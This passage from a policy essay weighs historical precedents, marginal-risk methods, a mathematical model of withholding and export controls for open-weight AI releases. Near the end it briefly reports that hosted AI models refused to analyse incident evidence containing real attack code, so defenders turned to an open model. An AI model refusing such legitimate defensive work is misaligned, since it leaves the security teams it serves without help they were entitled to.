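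The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, which weakens critics' frequent objection that AI has had no such event to create agreement about the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams in Hatz's review, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a shared benefit in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The treaty also offered civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb, and an AI version would need a similar offer. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, 30 of them with the graphics chips that AI needs. Many other countries depend on downloadable models if they want AI they can run and adapt themselves. Gomes argues that restricting these models without providing an alternative would push users towards unmonitored services. That is plausible, but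 his evidence is mostly about chip smuggling and employees using forbidden chatbots at work, which supports the argument only indirectly.

### The encryption precedent

Many people conclude from the encryption dispute that governments cannot contain published code and should punish harmful conduct instead. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, makes this case for the Atlantic Council. He wants Washington to prosecute fraud and the theft of trade secrets, keep advanced chips from prohibited buyers, and refuse to buy models it distrusts, while letting private companies run any published weights. He argues that a ban would deprive American start-ups of models that foreign competitors could still use. He cites a survey by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, in which nearly half the founders who answered said that open-weight models powered their products.

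Vermeer, who has no such investment, also warns policymakers against any system that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of weights. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models will be porous and proposes instead deciding how to release each model based on that model's risks.

Encryption also left a constitutional question unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Those might include a firm deadline for officials to decide and a right to appeal to a judge, both of which Bernstein lacked when he wanted to publish his encryption program.

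The best objection to using encryption as the precedent is that encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Strong encryption makes a criminal harder to catch, but it doesn't break into a hospital's computers or help anyone make a virus. A model that finds and exploits security flaws can break into those computers, and it protects only the people who use it on their own systems. The spread of encryption turned out fairly well for the public, but that is weak evidence that the spread of such a model would too.

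As with printed guns and spyware, punishment also works best on people who can be found and have something to lose. It will do little to deter a hacker whose government protects him and nothing to deter a terrorist who expects to die.

A reply in Tech Policy Press accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should still be regulated. Under its proposal, developers of both open and closed models would have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This is more practical than trying to contain copies, because the duty falls on a known company before it publishes, but it works only if the regulator has authority over that company. The encryption precedent fits foreign publishers best, since a strict American rule would not stop a release in Beijing.

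### The genetic engineering precedent

Vermeer's choice of precedent depends on the type of AI. If it is dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear control, perhaps including an international agency. If the danger is minimal, he would leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as governments did with the internet. If the AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering, in which researchers and trusted public bodies agreed on rules together, and he warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption.

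A leading open-weight model takes great resources to train but relatively little to run, so it can move from Vermeer's nuclear category to something close to his genetic engineering category on the day its developer publishes the weights. Developers would need to agree on rules before then.

Such an agreement has some chance of working because only a few companies can train a leading open model. Z.ai's two-week delay and DeepSeek's release policy suggest that some of them will restrain themselves without being ordered to. But the biologists who paused their work in 1974 faced a fairly narrow question about laboratory safety and had no products at stake, whereas AI companies are competing for customers. Vermeer also notes that even many signers of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it.

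Norms among biologists have also failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite Chinese regulations and public warnings from other scientists. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer counts the case as a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A developer who broke a norm against publishing a dangerous model could do more lasting damage, since anyone could copy the model for free.

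### What a release adds, and for whom

None of the precedents can settle whether a particular model is safe to publish. To judge that, analysts estimate its marginal risk, meaning the risk its release would add, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as fraudulent e-mail, and works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could adjust, and states what remains uncertain. The team checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had left some out.

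The procedure guards against blaming a model for advice that is already in a library book. But if each release is compared only with current alternatives, many small additions to risk can add up to a large one. A regulator could track the total by also comparing every release with what was available on one fixed date. A hosted model of equal ability is also not a full substitute for an open-weight one, because its provider can close a criminal's account.

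Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each side can understand and apply it, and whether defenders have a fix they can deploy widely. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the manufacturer can write one correction for all its customers. Publishing a way to make a virus more contagious is less likely to favor defenders, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and must then reach millions of people. They therefore warned AI researchers against simply adopting the habits of computer security, where disclosure is common.

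An open model can help with both cyber and biological attacks, so the answer may differ between the two. Defenders may gain from wide access to a model that can find software flaws, if they install patches promptly. They have much less to gain from wide access to detailed advice on pathogens.

### What defenders do with a delay

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limits on access get harder to maintain as the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls. They therefore favor putting more effort into adapting to capabilities that have already spread. Society can make harmful use less likely, block the harm when someone attempts it, or repair the damage afterwards. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, applied similar reasoning to misuse in 2025. The most advanced models show which capabilities will soon be widely available,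 and she calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". On this view, the benefit of withholding a model depends entirely on what defenders accomplish before an equivalent appears.

AI Frontiers similarly argues that export controls give a government time, which it then has to use. Adaptation has the practical advantage of not requiring perfect containment or an agreement with China. It also gives governments something to do about models that are already public.

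But open models recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months, which may not be enough time to build defences. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval, and that was exceptionally fast. The American policy on screening DNA orders also allows about eleven months between announcement and full effect. Adaptation therefore seems more promising against hacking than against biological attack, unless governments build the biological defences before a model makes them urgent.

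### A model of withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put these ideas into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a dual-use AI model and can choose among four policies:

- keep it under controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish the weights at once with built-in protections;
- publish them at once with few protections.

Commey then divides everyone else into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model, imitate it through distillation or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some have few other ways to get such a model.

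Each group's access to a substitute depends on a rate λ, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. The chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If a substitute would be worth *q* to a group, then publishing the model adds this much to its expected capability at that date:

added capability = *q* × e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait about 12.6 months on average for a substitute (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 17 months (λ = 0.70). After a year of withholding, 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack one. Commey sets *q* at 1.10 for the attackers and 0.95 for the defenders. Multiplying *q* by those shares gives a gain from publication of 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for the defenders, so withholding would have held back the defenders slightly more.

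The model's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders find substitutes faster, publication helps those attackers more. In another of Commey's examples, where defenders are much faster, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. In either case, opportunistic attackers get nearly the full benefit of publication because they had few alternatives.

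Commey compares the four policies by adding up the benefits of access and subtracting the harm. Harm grows at an increasing rate as attackers pull further ahead of defenders. Open releases also receive a one-time penalty because nobody can recall them. In the baseline, the best policy gives selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

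He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with built-in protections came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publication with few protections in 7 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions and are not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent when he widened the ranges and fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed them.

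The speed at which attackers find substitutes also mattered less than the paper's title might suggest. Controlled access was best in 25 per cent of cases where attackers were slowest to find substitutes, and in 13 per cent where they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference. Controlled access was best in under 3 per cent of cases where such misuse was rare, and in 38 per cent where it was common. Someone who expects many casual criminals to use a model can therefore accept Commey's mathematics and still want to withhold the model. The assumed benefits of wide access also had a large effect.

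Commey makes several simplifying assumptions that favour one side or the other: that sophisticated attackers can remove all built-in protections, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that published weights are usable at once. The last assumption fits small models better than Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. When Commey allows for delays after publication, immediate release beats early access for defenders only if defenders start using the model before sophisticated attackers do.

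Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long attackers and defenders wait. Controls on hosted models have hindered a defender in at least one case. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 attack because hosted models had refused to analyse evidence containing real attack code. But the company did not name those models, and a single case cannot show how often this happens.

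### Four months or twelve

A small example shows how much a delay might be worth. Suppose a company gives security teams early access to a model that finds software flaws and withholds it from everyone else, until a rival publishes an equivalent. Commey's formula gives the chance that a typical team puts its defences in place before the rival's release and before sophisticated attackers get a substitute in some other way:

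chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work, so they need 1/μ years on average. The attackers' rate λ stays at 0.95, and τ is the number of years until the rival's release.

| Average time defenders need | Rival publishes after 4 months | Rival publishes after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 93% |
| 2.4 months | 72% | 84% |
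| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 50% | 70% |
| 24 months | 13% | 26% |

At the baseline speed, eight more months of delay raise the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. Defenders who worked twice as fast would have a 72 per cent chance with a delay of only four months. The longer delay makes almost no difference to teams that need just a month, and neither delay is likely to be long enough for an organisation that takes two years to replace its software.

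The pattern matters more than the exact percentages. Commey's model leaves out events that give attackers and defenders a substitute at the same moment, so the example treats the rival's release like a public release the company had planned. His rate for attackers already partly accounts for rival releases, so the figures are probably a little low. A real company would not know the rival's date in advance. The formula also counts defences that arrive a month late as failures, although they still prevent later attacks.

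### Export controls at selected points

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints, and only then. This is more defensible than trying to license every copy of a model, and it fits the history of encryption and centrifuges, where controls worked best on things that few suppliers could provide.

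The machines that make advanced chips meet that test best, followed by the chips themselves. A second Just Security article is sceptical of export controls in general but agrees that they still impose meaningful costs and delays in chip-making equipment. It argues that export controls cannot determine which country leads in AI. Controls on unpublished weights also make some sense, because only the developer and perhaps a few partners hold copies. The case for controlling published weights, or ordinary use of a hosted model, is much weaker.

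A control on hosted models can also weaken the supplier's position. After the American order of June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, President Macron of France warned that such a "switch" would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Chinese models already handled about 61 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. The figure covers only one service, but it suggests that customers who lose access to an American model have alternatives.

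Chip controls would help with open weights mainly by delaying the rival's release. The example suggests that extending a four-month lead to twelve months would greatly benefit defenders who need about five months, but would do very little for those who need one month. A government would therefore get more from tighter chip controls if it also paid hospitals and water companies to replace their old software.
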